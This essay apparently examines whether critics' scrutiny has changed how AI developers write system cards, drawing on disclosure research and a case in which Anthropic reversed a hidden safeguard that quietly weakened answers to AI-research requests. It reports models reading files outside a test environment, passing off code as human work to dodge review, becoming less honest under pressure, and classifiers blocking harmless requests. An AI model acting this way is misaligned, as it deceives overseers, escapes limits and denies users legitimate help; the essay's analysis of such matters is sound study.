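# Whether outside scrutiny has changed how frontier system cards are written

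## System cards, their outside readers and the two accounts of change

A system card is the safety document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes what the model can do, how staff and outside testers probed it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, what safeguards it has, and why the developer judged it fit to release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all publish such documents for their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Google calls its version a model card and some others use the term model report, but these are the same kind of document.

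People outside the companies have read system cards closely since about 2023, and later cards differ a good deal from earlier ones, but it is not obvious that this scrutiny caused the change. Developers may have given critics more of what they asked for. They may also have learned to write cards that are harder to criticize, or have changed them for reasons that had little to do with critics.

### From model card to system card

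The system card descends from the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany any trained machine-learning model, and they presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. They worried that models worked less well for some groups than for others. Researchers had shown that commercial face-analysis systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, but only after companies had put the systems to use. A model card would break test results down by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these. The template had nine sections, which ranged from basic details and intended use through test data and results to ethical considerations and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues left much to the developer's discretion. They allowed that a company might be unable to describe its training data, and they did not ask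 anyone to reveal proprietary techniques.

Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced the newer name, "system card", with a prototype covering how Instagram ranks posts in the feed. Meta reasoned that a product usually combines several models with ordinary software and human reviewers, so a card for one model leaves out much of what users encounter. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) described the design, which gives an overview of a system's components, how they interact, and how they use data. Meta also warned that too much detail could help attackers reverse-engineer a system.

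OpenAI kept the name "system card" but used it for a different purpose. With GPT-4, in March 2023, it released a 60-page card about the dangers of a general-purpose model and what the company had done about them. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* (2023), which covers GPT-4's ability to interpret images, credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration in a footnote. More than fifty experts took part in the testing for the GPT-4 card, as Samadi (2026) recounts in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, and OpenAI stated in the card that its examples were selective and many of its evaluations incomplete. Any claim that cards have since become more hedged has to take these early caveats into account.

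System cards have no standard format. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that Microsoft publishes much the same information under the name Transparency Notes. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five frontier models and found that xAI concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, Google covered training data and sustainability, and OpenAI offered the most extensive safety testing. Across these documents and 100 cards from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, the study found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. A developer can add, rename or drop a section without breaking any template, so anyone comparing two cards has to check whether content that seems to be missing appears under another heading.

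### What one card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a recent example. It is no longer the company's newest, since *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. Fable and Mythos are two names for one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos, which is for vetted customers, relaxes some of those safeguards.

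The card runs to a little over 200 pages. After a summary and short notes on training data and contract workers come seven groups of tests:

- catastrophic risks, chiefly chemical and biological weapons and AI that acts or does research on its own;
- skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the strength of the safeguards against misuse of it;
- responses to harmful requests, including child safety, self-harm and political bias;
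- safety when the model operates a computer for someone, including its resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file;
- alignment, meaning whether the model deceives users, cheats at tasks or evades oversight;
- model welfare, on whether the model may have interests of its own;
- ordinary capabilities, from programming to legal work.

The biology pages show how a developer uses test results to reach a decision. Anthropic sets two thresholds, capability levels at which it would treat a model as dangerous. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists needed to devise a new one. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test with images, while experts averaged 0.221 on the same questions. On two long planning tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87,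 and Anthropic regards any score above 0.80 as notable. It did poorly on a test of designing DNA that evades commercial screening, meeting every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, though Anthropic doubts that this test is a good measure of real danger. The company concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1 and applied the corresponding protections.

Several of those scores come from an earlier version of the model without its safeguards, because refusals had lowered the results. Choosing which version to test is part of elicitation, along with the prompts, tools and number of attempts that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. The decision on CB-2 rested more on judgement. Experts worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, and no expert has yet put any Anthropic model at the level of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic judged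 that the model falls short of CB-2, citing its weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, wrote one passage in the card. It had ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, and added that it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

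In the same document, Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and reported that a testing partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. It disclosed that it had omitted from public documents many of its measures of how much AI speeds up its own research, because they were too sensitive, and that it had stopped running an older set of automated research tests because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them.

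### How a card differs from a safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if a model has them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The framework sets out the rules, and a system card reports how the developer applied them to one model. Under Anthropic's rule on automated research, for example, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerated AI progress. In the September card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 meets neither condition. For Samadi, the framework is valuable to outsiders because they can judge later cards against its commitments.

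Anthropic publishes a third kind of document, a risk report that covers all its models at once and appears on its own schedule, so a card need only describe what the new model changes. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as web pages, with a shorter companion, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. These arrangements make it harder to compare cards across years, because a passage that disappears from a card may have moved to another document.

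### Who reads the cards

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, goes through the major cards section by section. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published two days after Fable 5.2 launched, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but asked what higher number would have changed it, and disputed the finding that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Even he glossed over whatever had changed little since previous cards in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*. Simon Willison, a programmer who helped create the Django web framework, posts notes on new cards on his blog and watches for security problems such as prompt injection.

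Other critics concentrate on the evidence. Zach Stein-Perlman, through the website AI Lab Watch, has pressed developers on whether their test results support their conclusions, including what result would have counted as dangerous and whether the testers brought out the model's full ability. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* sets a similar standard: an outsider should be able to follow the reasoning from measured behaviour to safety claim, and from there to protections and remaining risk.

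Ranking projects produce scores from such reading. Researchers at Stanford University run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on disclosure, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades them in its AI Safety Index. Mamirov and colleagues automated the work by having three language models vote on whether public documents cover each of 23 topics in detail, only mention it or omit it.

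External evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, test the models themselves. They depend on the developer for access, so they have closer ties to the company than other readers do. The practice goes back at least to GPT-4, when OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center early access to test the model for power-seeking behaviour. In *GPT-4*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader cited the passage about this as a possible sign of good cooperation between organisations. Developers can also learn from such praise what outsiders want to see. Evaluators can publish their own findings too. Shortly before Anthropic's November card, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company about 1.9-fold, and Mowshowitz promptly compared that figure with the card's conclusion.

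### Two accounts of the change

According to the responsive account, developers changed later cards to give critics what they asked for. Developers want customers, officials and their own staff to trust them. Public complaints show them what is missing, and adding it to the next card may be easier than facing the same complaint again. Mamirov and colleagues state the underlying premise, that documentation improves once outsiders can credibly evaluate it.

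On the defensive account, companies changed later cards to give critics less to use. The attention that rewards a good answer also makes a plain admission risky, because somebody will quote it. Without writing anything false, a company can protect itself by qualifying a result heavily, placing it among two hundred pages of other results, or dropping the test that caused trouble. Samadi similarly warns of cards that turn open questions into polished categories and describe protections while leaving the remaining danger unclear.

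| Feature | If cards became responsive | If cards became defensive |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Cards arrive by release day; changes follow specific requests | Cards arrive after the first wave of attention; changes follow embarrassing coverage |
| Content | The items critics named appear: thresholds, human baselines, elicitation details | New material covers undisputed subjects; the disputed points stay vague |
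| Outside testing | Evaluators get more time and access, and report unwelcome findings in their own words | Evaluators' names appear, with little about their access or disagreements |
| Length | Cards grow as developers add answers | Cards grow as developers add bulk around weak points |
| Wording | Caveats attach to a particular result and explain its weakness | General disclaimers spread over every result |
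| Omissions | Gaps shrink, and developers announce and explain those that remain | Gaps open without notice where earlier cards drew criticism |

Length doesn't help in choosing between the two accounts, since a longer card is consistent with both. Hedged wording is nearly as ambiguous. In the September card, for example, Anthropic reported testing a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards on running online influence campaigns. The model scored within the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and used simulated people as targets. Readers could see this either as disclosure of an awkward score and the test's weaknesses or as an attempt to explain away a threshold that had been reached.

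Whether a company meets a specific request is better evidence. Mowshowitz asked what result would have triggered CB-2. If a later card states one, that would favour the responsive account; if the biology section grows longer and still doesn't state one, that would favour the defensive account. Both accounts could be true, for different companies or for different chapters of the same card. Both also assume that outside readers had some effect, which may be wrong.

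### Four checks on cause

A change to a system card can be credited to outside scrutiny only if it came after the criticism. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, each with a card, and commentators respond to every card, so almost any change follows some complaint. Timing is therefore weak evidence that scrutiny caused a change. It is more useful for ruling influence out, since a complaint made days before publication probably came too late to shape the text.

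The change should also match what the critic asked for. The match is close if a critic requests the expert score on a named virology test and the next card includes it, but there is hardly any match if a critic requests "more transparency" and the next card is longer. For the defensive account, the same check is whether the specific passages critics attacked became shorter or vaguer, or were removed.

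A third check is whether the developer acknowledges the link. Changelogs, which list what a developer altered after first publication, may leave out the reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June, has changelog entries dated 11 June that credit the Center for AI Safety for its part in a virology test and correct mislabelled charts, but they do not name anyone who asked for the changes. The check is also lopsided, since a company gains by announcing that it listened but has good reason to keep quiet about cutting a paragraph because critics kept quoting it. A developer's silence is therefore weak evidence against the defensive account, which would need evidence from former employees or internal documents.

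Finally, no other cause should explain the change equally well. New laws, competitors' practices and stronger models can all change a card without outside criticism. In the September card, for instance, Anthropic describes its use of external evaluators as part of its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document that sets out how it meets Californian and European rules. Critics had wanted outside testing for years, so either their criticism or the legal duty could explain its use. Comparing companies can sometimes separate such causes. If several developers face the same law and only the one that critics singled out changes its card, the criticism becomes the more likely explanation.

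## How companies in other industries report under scrutiny

Environmental reports and financial filings have a much longer history than system cards, and researchers have compared them across thousands of companies. They have found that some companies disclose more when somebody is checking, while others disclose less or fill their reports with generic text. People suspect both kinds of behaviour in system cards.

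### Why the threat of exposure can silence a company

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, modelled a company whose environmental report may be checked by an activist. They define greenwash as publishing good environmental news while withholding bad news, so a greenwashing company need not publish anything false. One of their examples is a US government programme that let electric utilities report on individual projects instead of their total emissions. Participants reported reductions between 1995 and 2003, while their actual emissions rose.

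The company in the model has two activities. Each one turns out to be either a success, which adds an amount *u* to the company's value, or a failure, which adds a smaller amount *d*. Everyone knows the probability of success, *r*. Events then run in this order:

1. The manager learns the outcome of each activity with probability *θ*. Investors cannot see whether the manager has learned it.
2. The manager chooses which known outcomes to publish. Outsiders can verify anything published, so the manager can withhold a result but cannot invent one.
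3. If the company publishes one success and nothing about the other activity, the activist investigates. When the company is hiding a failure, the activist proves it with probability *α* and runs a campaign that costs the company *P*. The expected penalty for greenwash is therefore *αP*.
4. Investors value the company from what it published and what they infer from the gaps.

The manager wants the highest possible valuation. The choice is easy when the known outcomes are all good or all bad, because the manager publishes successes and keeps quiet about failures. It gets harder when the manager knows of one success and one failure. Publishing both earns *u* + *d*. Publishing only the success looks better but risks the penalty. Publishing nothing carries no penalty, because the activist punishes only hypocrisy, not bad results.

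Suppose a success is worth 10, a failure is worth 0, and the manager has an even chance of learning each outcome. The table applies Lyon and Maxwell's formulas to two companies with this mixed record, one with a poor reputation (a 20% chance of success) and one with a good reputation (80%). It assumes that investors correctly anticipate what each company will do.

| Chance of success | Expected penalty | Value if it publishes both | Value if it publishes only the success | Value if it publishes nothing | Best choice |
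|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 10 | 11.1 | 2.2 | Only the success |
| 80% | 0 | 10 | 16.7 | 13.3 | Only the success |
| 20% | 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.2 | Both |
| 80% | 10 | 10 | 8.0 | 12.7 | Nothing |

Without a penalty, both companies greenwash. An expected penalty of 10 equals the most that a company could gain by hiding a failure, so both stop. The first company then discloses its failure along with its success, because investors expected little of it and a proven success still helps. The second company does better by disclosing nothing, because investors assume that its activities probably went well and that its manager may not know the results yet.

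A weaker penalty leaves some greenwash. If the expected penalty is 3, a company with a 60% chance of success still publishes only its good result, because that is worth 11.3 after the penalty, compared with 10 for publishing both results. More pressure always reduces greenwash in this model, but it can also reduce how much the public learns.

Whether a company discloses everything depends partly on how likely investors think the manager is to know the results. With a penalty of 10 or more, a company publishes its mixed record in full only if *r* is below 1/(2 − *θ*), which is 0.67 in the example. If the manager has a 90% chance of knowing each outcome, the cut-off rises to 0.91 and the well-regarded company publishes both results, because silence would now be worth only 5.7. Lyon and Maxwell therefore favour policies that push companies to measure their own environmental impact, since a company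 known to have the figures can't plausibly claim ignorance.

The model leaves out some of what the defensive account describes. Its activist never attacks a company for admitting a failure, and its manager cannot disclose a failure in vague language or place it late in a long report.

### Which companies report selectively

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental matters in their annual reports, according to research by Patten that Lyon and Maxwell cite. Exxon had to describe the accident, but its competitors also wrote more, which Lyon and Maxwell attribute to closer scrutiny of the whole industry. Their explanation is plausible, but the amount of space doesn't show whether the extra material was useful.

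In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) applied a better measure to 4,750 public companies from 45 countries, covering 2004 to 2007. The measure is the share of relevant environmental indicators that a company published, minus the share of its total environmental damage that those indicators covered. Marquis and Toffel explain it in an earlier working paper with the same title, using the example of a railway company that publishes figures for 22 of its 27 pollutants, or 81%, which account for only 51% of the damage it does. Its score is 0.30, which suggests that it has left out some of the worst items. A company scores zero if it publishes either everything or nothing.

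In the working paper, companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed. A fall of one standard deviation in environmental performance went with a fall of about 0.44 standard deviations in selective disclosure. That fits the prediction that companies with poor prospects gain from candour. Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange were also less selective, with an average score of −0.106, compared with −0.051 for the rest. Both averages are below zero, so the typical company was not hiding its worst pollutants.

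The evidence on scrutiny itself is weaker. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016), a short account of the study on the blog Work in Progress, names scrutiny from civil society as a key influence. But in the working paper, neither civil liberties nor the number of environmental groups per head in a company's home country had an overall effect. They did matter for heavy polluters, which were especially unlikely to report selectively where activists were numerous and free to speak. Marquis and Toffel also acknowledge that they could not observe motives. They compared companies under different degrees of pressure and did not follow any one company from a complaint to its next report.

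### What happens when a regulator asks

Comment letters from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) come closer to such a test. SEC staff review companies' filings and write to ask for an explanation, a correction or more detail. Researchers can see from the letters what the staff requested and when, and can then check what the company did next.

Companies often comply. In *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting*, Johnston and Petacchi (2017) found that more than 17% of the cases they studied led to an immediate amended filing. After a case closed, share prices reacted more strongly to the company's earnings, and the part of trading costs that reflects fear of better-informed traders fell. Both changes suggest that investors had better information. *SEC Oversight on Climate-Related Disclosures*, by Cong, Li and colleagues, found that recipients of letters about climate change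 in 2021 and 2022 wrote more about climate risk in later annual filings. The increase was larger where the share price had dropped further when the SEC published the letter. The researchers counted climate-related word pairs, which is better evidence of how much companies disclosed than of the quality of the disclosure.

Publicity seems to matter a good deal. A study by Duro and colleagues, summarized by the research firm Audit Analytics, compared reviews whose letters became public with reviews that stayed private. Share prices reacted 10% more strongly to earnings in the 360 days after a public review began, but their reaction did not change after a private one. Companies under public review also wrote longer narratives and were less likely to have to restate their accounts later, so in this case extra length came with better reporting.

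Compliance doesn't always help readers, however. *The Association Between SEC Comment Letter Review and Analyst ETR Forecast Accuracy* (Ehinger, 2017) found that analysts predicted companies' tax rates less accurately after the companies revised their tax disclosures at the SEC's prompting. *The Readability of Company Responses to SEC Comment Letters* (2019), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes research linking less readable replies to longer reviews and to more restatements and amendments. The SEC can keep writing to a company until it gets an answer it accepts, but newsletter authors have no such power over AI developers.

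### Longer reports and generic wording

Public companies in the United States file an annual report called a 10-K, and these reports have grown much as system cards have. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) covers 75,991 reports from 10,452 companies. Their median length rose from 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. The reports also became more repetitive, harder to read and less specific, with more boilerplate (standard language that many companies could use unchanged).

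Dyer and colleagues found that litigation risk, business complexity and globalization explained little of the trend. They used software that groups words that tend to appear together into topics and estimates how much of each document a topic fills. Three of the 150 topics accounted for virtually all the growth: the valuation of assets at current prices, internal financial controls, and risk factors. Each grew sharply in the year when a new rule on it took effect.

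The rules therefore explain most of the length, but some of it may still be padding. Companies often wrote about requirements that had little to do with their business, and did so in particularly generic and repetitive language. Miller (2017), in a published discussion of the paper, advised caution about drawing strong conclusions from any single finding because the study takes such a high-level view. Dyer and colleagues likewise present their results as descriptive. Even so, page counts alone would not have shown that the rules were the main cause.

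AI has since become a subject of these filings. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for AI-related terms. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% in filings for 2020 to 43% in filings for 2024. Of 385 matches they checked by hand, only two were unrelated to AI.

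The researchers read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies. Ten were the largest US technology companies, 20 were chosen at random, and 20 had named AI as a risk for the first time in 2024 without describing it as part of their business. Most of the sentences concerned legal and competitive risks. The technology companies tended to attribute wider social harms to misuse by other people, and when they mentioned flaws in AI systems, they usually did so in general or hypothetical terms. Meta, for example, wrote of "significant risks" in developing AI and offered "no assurance" that it would benefit the business. A few companies were more direct. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment company, admitted that neither it nor the businesses it owns could fully validate how AI tools reach their outputs.

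Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic method for measuring boilerplate, so their finding of vague wording rests on their reading of this small sample. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, graded it by using a language model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by UK-listed companies. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% did so substantively, which required a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. The 4.3% is probably too low, because Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the grade that most of its passages received, so one substantive paragraph among several generic ones would not count. The gap is still very wide, and it is consistent with the American results.

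None of the 50 American companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities in the sentences studied. They included Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, which both publish system cards that are evidently much more forthcoming. Part of the reason is that a 10-K has to cover only the risks that matter to the company or its investors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that fear of legal liability may discourage companies from admitting technical limitations.

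### How far system cards share these conditions

Companies in these studies reported more fully when outsiders knew the companies had the information, asked for something specific and could find out if it was missing. System cards partly meet the first condition. If a developer's safety framework names a capability and the system card gives no result for it, readers have good reason to ask why. But outsiders may not know about experiments outside the framework unless the developer mentions them, as Anthropic did with the internal research measures it withheld.

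The chance of detecting selective reporting also varies within a single card. Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public programming benchmark and compare the scores, but hardly anyone outside the company can repeat a biological weapons test on a version without safeguards. By Lyon and Maxwell's reasoning, companies should be more tempted to report selectively in the biology chapter than in the programming chapter, even though the biology results matter more for safety.

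Omissions are harder to prove when reports have no standard format. Marquis and Toffel could score a railway company because they had a list of its relevant pollutants and an estimate of the damage from each. There is no agreed list of the tests a system card should report, and no agreed weights for them. The fixed indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index are the nearest substitute. Developers are about as free to choose which tests to report as the utilities were to choose which projects to report.

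The penalty for a poor card is mostly reputational, although Californian and European rules have begun to add legal duties. The SEC studies are therefore an optimistic guide to what a blogger or a ranking project can achieve, because companies that receive a comment letter are answering an authority that can punish them. A reputational penalty also depends on what people already think of the developer. In the model, well-regarded companies are the most likely to go silent under pressure, so a developer known for taking safety seriously might have more to lose from publishing a mixed result than a rival with a weaker reputation. Developers can't easily stay silent when readers expect a card with every major release, but they can still publish the card and leave out the result.

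The 10-K rules led companies that had little to say on the subject to write a great deal about it. Developers could respond the same way if regulators require every system card to cover a topic without specifying what evidence it must contain.

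## Cases in which a specific criticism preceded a change to a card

In June 2026, readers objected to one passage in an Anthropic system card, and the company rewrote the passage within two days. This is the closest AI developers have come to receiving the kind of comment letter that the SEC sends public companies about their filings.

### The hidden safeguard in the Fable 5 card

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June with a 319-page system card. Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model, in having a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). If a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

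According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic described an exception on page 13 for requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train very large models or designing AI chips. Fable itself would still answer these requests, but less well, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes most of the passage. Anthropic said it might alter the user's prompt, apply steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity that steer its behaviour), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains the model by adjusting a small number of its parameters. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It justified the restriction on the grounds that Fable might speed up rivals who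 lacked comparable safeguards, and that Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

Someone pasted the passage into the comments on the discussion site Hacker News 52 minutes after a link to Anthropic's card went up there. Early the next morning, Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog, credited Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it, and said he disliked a model that "silently corrupts its replies".

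The critics included people who usually side with Anthropic. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported complaints from open-source researchers, AI safety experts and Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led the company's effort to develop an AI scientist. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

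Late on Wednesday, Anthropic apologized, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did for biology and cybersecurity.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained the trade-off. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so the company has to make it broader, and it then catches more innocent requests. A hidden safeguard can be much narrower.

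Mowshowitz accepted this reasoning but thought Anthropic had ignored a larger drawback. If users know that hidden interference is possible, they may suspect it whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd. He would rather Anthropic openly switched to a weaker model in 0.3% of cases than secretly did so in 0.03%.

### What the critics asked for and what they got

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, made the request that most closely matches what Anthropic did next. On release day, he asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic didn't have a classifier that downgraded AI research requests. Anthropic announced one the next day.

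Other critics wanted more than a notice. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* criticized the restriction even with the notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic would still downgrade some requests, and that it now cited national security as well as its terms of service. A spokesperson gave the example of foreign adversaries using Claude to optimize their chips.

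The change passes the four checks on cause about as well as any public case could:

- **Timing.** Anthropic announced the change about a day and a half after it published the card, with no new model or card in between.
- **Match.** Lambert had asked for this particular mechanism, and nearly everyone had complained about the secrecy.
- **Acknowledgement.** Anthropic apologized in public and told users that they should have been able to see the safeguard. It didn't name any critic.
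- **Other causes.** There are no obvious ones. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, the company suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US export-control directive, but by then it had already reversed the policy.

Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing shortly before the launch. That may have made it more sensitive to bad publicity, but this would be a reason the criticism worked, not a separate cause of the change. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to get right, so it might have intended to make this one visible eventually, but the backlash would still explain why it acted that week.

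However, the critics objected to how Fable treated its users, and their criticism changed the product. Anthropic then had to revise the card because it described a safeguard that no longer existed. The responsive account is instead about whether developers report their evidence more fully when outsiders ask them to, and most of the people who were angry about page 13 weren't asking for a better document.

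### How the text of the card changed

Anthropic published the revised card on 11 June with a changelog. The table compares the revised card with the original, using the passages that readers copied and the changelog's description of the rest.

| Subject | Original card, 9 June | Revised card, 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a flagged request | Fable gives a weaker answer without telling the user | In the apps, an Opus model answers and the user sees a notice; developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a reason |
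| Why Anthropic restricts such requests | Concern about rivals with weaker safeguards; terms of service | Almost the same wording |
| How many requests it affects | About 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations | No figure; Anthropic says the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research |
| Risk that Claude undermines research at other AI companies | A footnote on the alignment of models under the hidden safeguard | No footnote |
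| Model welfare | Concerns about the hidden safeguard | The same subject, now labelled as concerning the initial version |

The revised card is much clearer about what a user will see but less informative about how often the safeguard operates. The old estimate applied to a narrower mechanism, so Anthropic was right to remove it, but the company didn't provide a new one. In the changelog, Anthropic accounts for removing the footnote and even the word "further", but doesn't mention removing the estimate.

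Anthropic also says little about the dispute in the changelog. It refers to "the initial version" of the safeguards and says that it has updated their behaviour, but it does not say, there or in the rewritten passages on safeguards and model welfare, that the initial version was hidden from users. The changelog page does link to a post from ClaudeDevs, the company's account for developers, which is apparently the announcement containing the apology. The cover is still dated 9 June.

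This makes the original policy harder to reconstruct. Quiroz-Gutierrez, for example, wrote that the first version of the safeguard switched users to a less capable model, although Anthropic had said it would not. Checking this now means relying on the copies made by Lambert, Mowshowitz, Willison and the Hacker News reader.

Anthropic did keep one awkward passage. In the section on model welfare, it reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly at reasoning, with signs of apparent distress. The version it launched didn't increase those signs. When staff explained the safeguard to Mythos 5 in interviews, the model raised concerns, and it later preferred the visible replacement. The section's heading refers to "competitive use safeguards", which is close to what critics had been saying about the company's motives. If Anthropic had only wanted to hide the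 episode, it would probably have removed the whole section.

### Whether Anthropic was punished for candour

Less encouragingly, a developer watching the reaction could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's mistake was disclosing the safeguard. Users would have had great difficulty detecting it themselves, since it affected 0.03% of traffic and left the model's answers looking helpful. They learned about it because Anthropic disclosed it.

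Mowshowitz came close to this view when he pointed out that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways its users can't see. The comparison is loose, because his examples were limits on sexual or violent material, which most users know about in general terms. Deliberately giving a paying customer a worse answer to a legitimate technical question is different. Still, Anthropic had disclosed a good deal about its own practice, including the techniques and the share of traffic.

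Unlike the activist in Lyon and Maxwell's model, some real readers attack companies for admitting failures. In the same Hacker News thread, one commenter responded to Anthropic's admission that Mythos 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The commenter was astonished that somebody had judged this acceptable, and added, "And then decide to write it down." A company's lawyers or press officers could conclude from that remark that it is safer to leave such admissions out.

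Most of the anger was about concealment. In its launch announcement, Anthropic had promised to tell users whenever the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation were triggered. The exception for AI research appeared deep in a very long document. Mowshowitz thought burying it there had itself damaged trust. On that view, Anthropic suffered for disclosing the policy badly, and would have done better to announce it prominently or not adopt it.

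Critics also gave the reversal some credit. Mowshowitz graded it "A+", though he gave the explanation only a B-minus. On 11 June, Lambert added a note to his essay praising the quick change but saying that it did not fully repair the broken trust. Keeping quiet about the safeguard would have been risky too, because several people inside Anthropic must have known about it, and a leak months later would have been far more damaging than disclosing it in a paragraph on page 13.

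### Safeguards in the September card

Any lasting lesson Anthropic drew from this episode should show in the card for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September. The disputed passage in the June card appeared in a section headed "Novel safeguards", which the September card does not have. In the September card's summary and introduction, Anthropic gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of subjects with additional safeguards but does not mention frontier AI development, nor does any heading in the table of contents. The body of the card may mention it, perhaps in the subsection on the effects of falling back to another model, but Anthropic gave the subject less prominence than it had in June.

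After a passage in the model's card drew criticism, the next version of the card no longer included the section containing it, as the defensive account would predict.

However, Anthropic may have dropped the safeguards section for reasons unrelated to the criticism. By September the safeguards were no longer novel, so a section with that title would have made little sense. The section may also have been cut simply to shorten the card, which was about a third shorter than before and omitted other material that had nothing to do with the dispute. In June, for instance, Anthropic gave five detailed examples of Mythos 5 falling short of a human researcher, including one in which the model tried to pass off its code as a person's work to avoid a second review. In September it described such failings only in general terms and said it would not quote specific cases.

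Other parts of the September card suggest that Anthropic had become more open about the drawbacks of its safeguards for users. It warned in the summary that its cybersecurity classifiers would keep blocking some harmless requests. The classifiers made fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch, it added, but were still more likely to fire than Claude Opus 5's. The June card's summary contained no comparable warning. Users had complained a great deal about overblocking in the meantime. One journalist at Understanding AI triggered a downgrade by asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" Those complaints may have contributed to the new warning, although it concerns visible blocking, not hidden interference.

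The company also continued to volunteer unflattering results. In its September summary, it reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and that it was less honest under pressure. These admissions resemble the one that shocked the Hacker News commenter in June.

Anthropic later gave the disputed subject less space and was more open about a related one, but neither change can be tied firmly to the June backlash. A stated rule that every safeguard will be visible to users would be much better evidence that Anthropic had learned from the criticism, but the summary and introduction of the September card contain no such rule.

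### A technical complaint with a slower outcome

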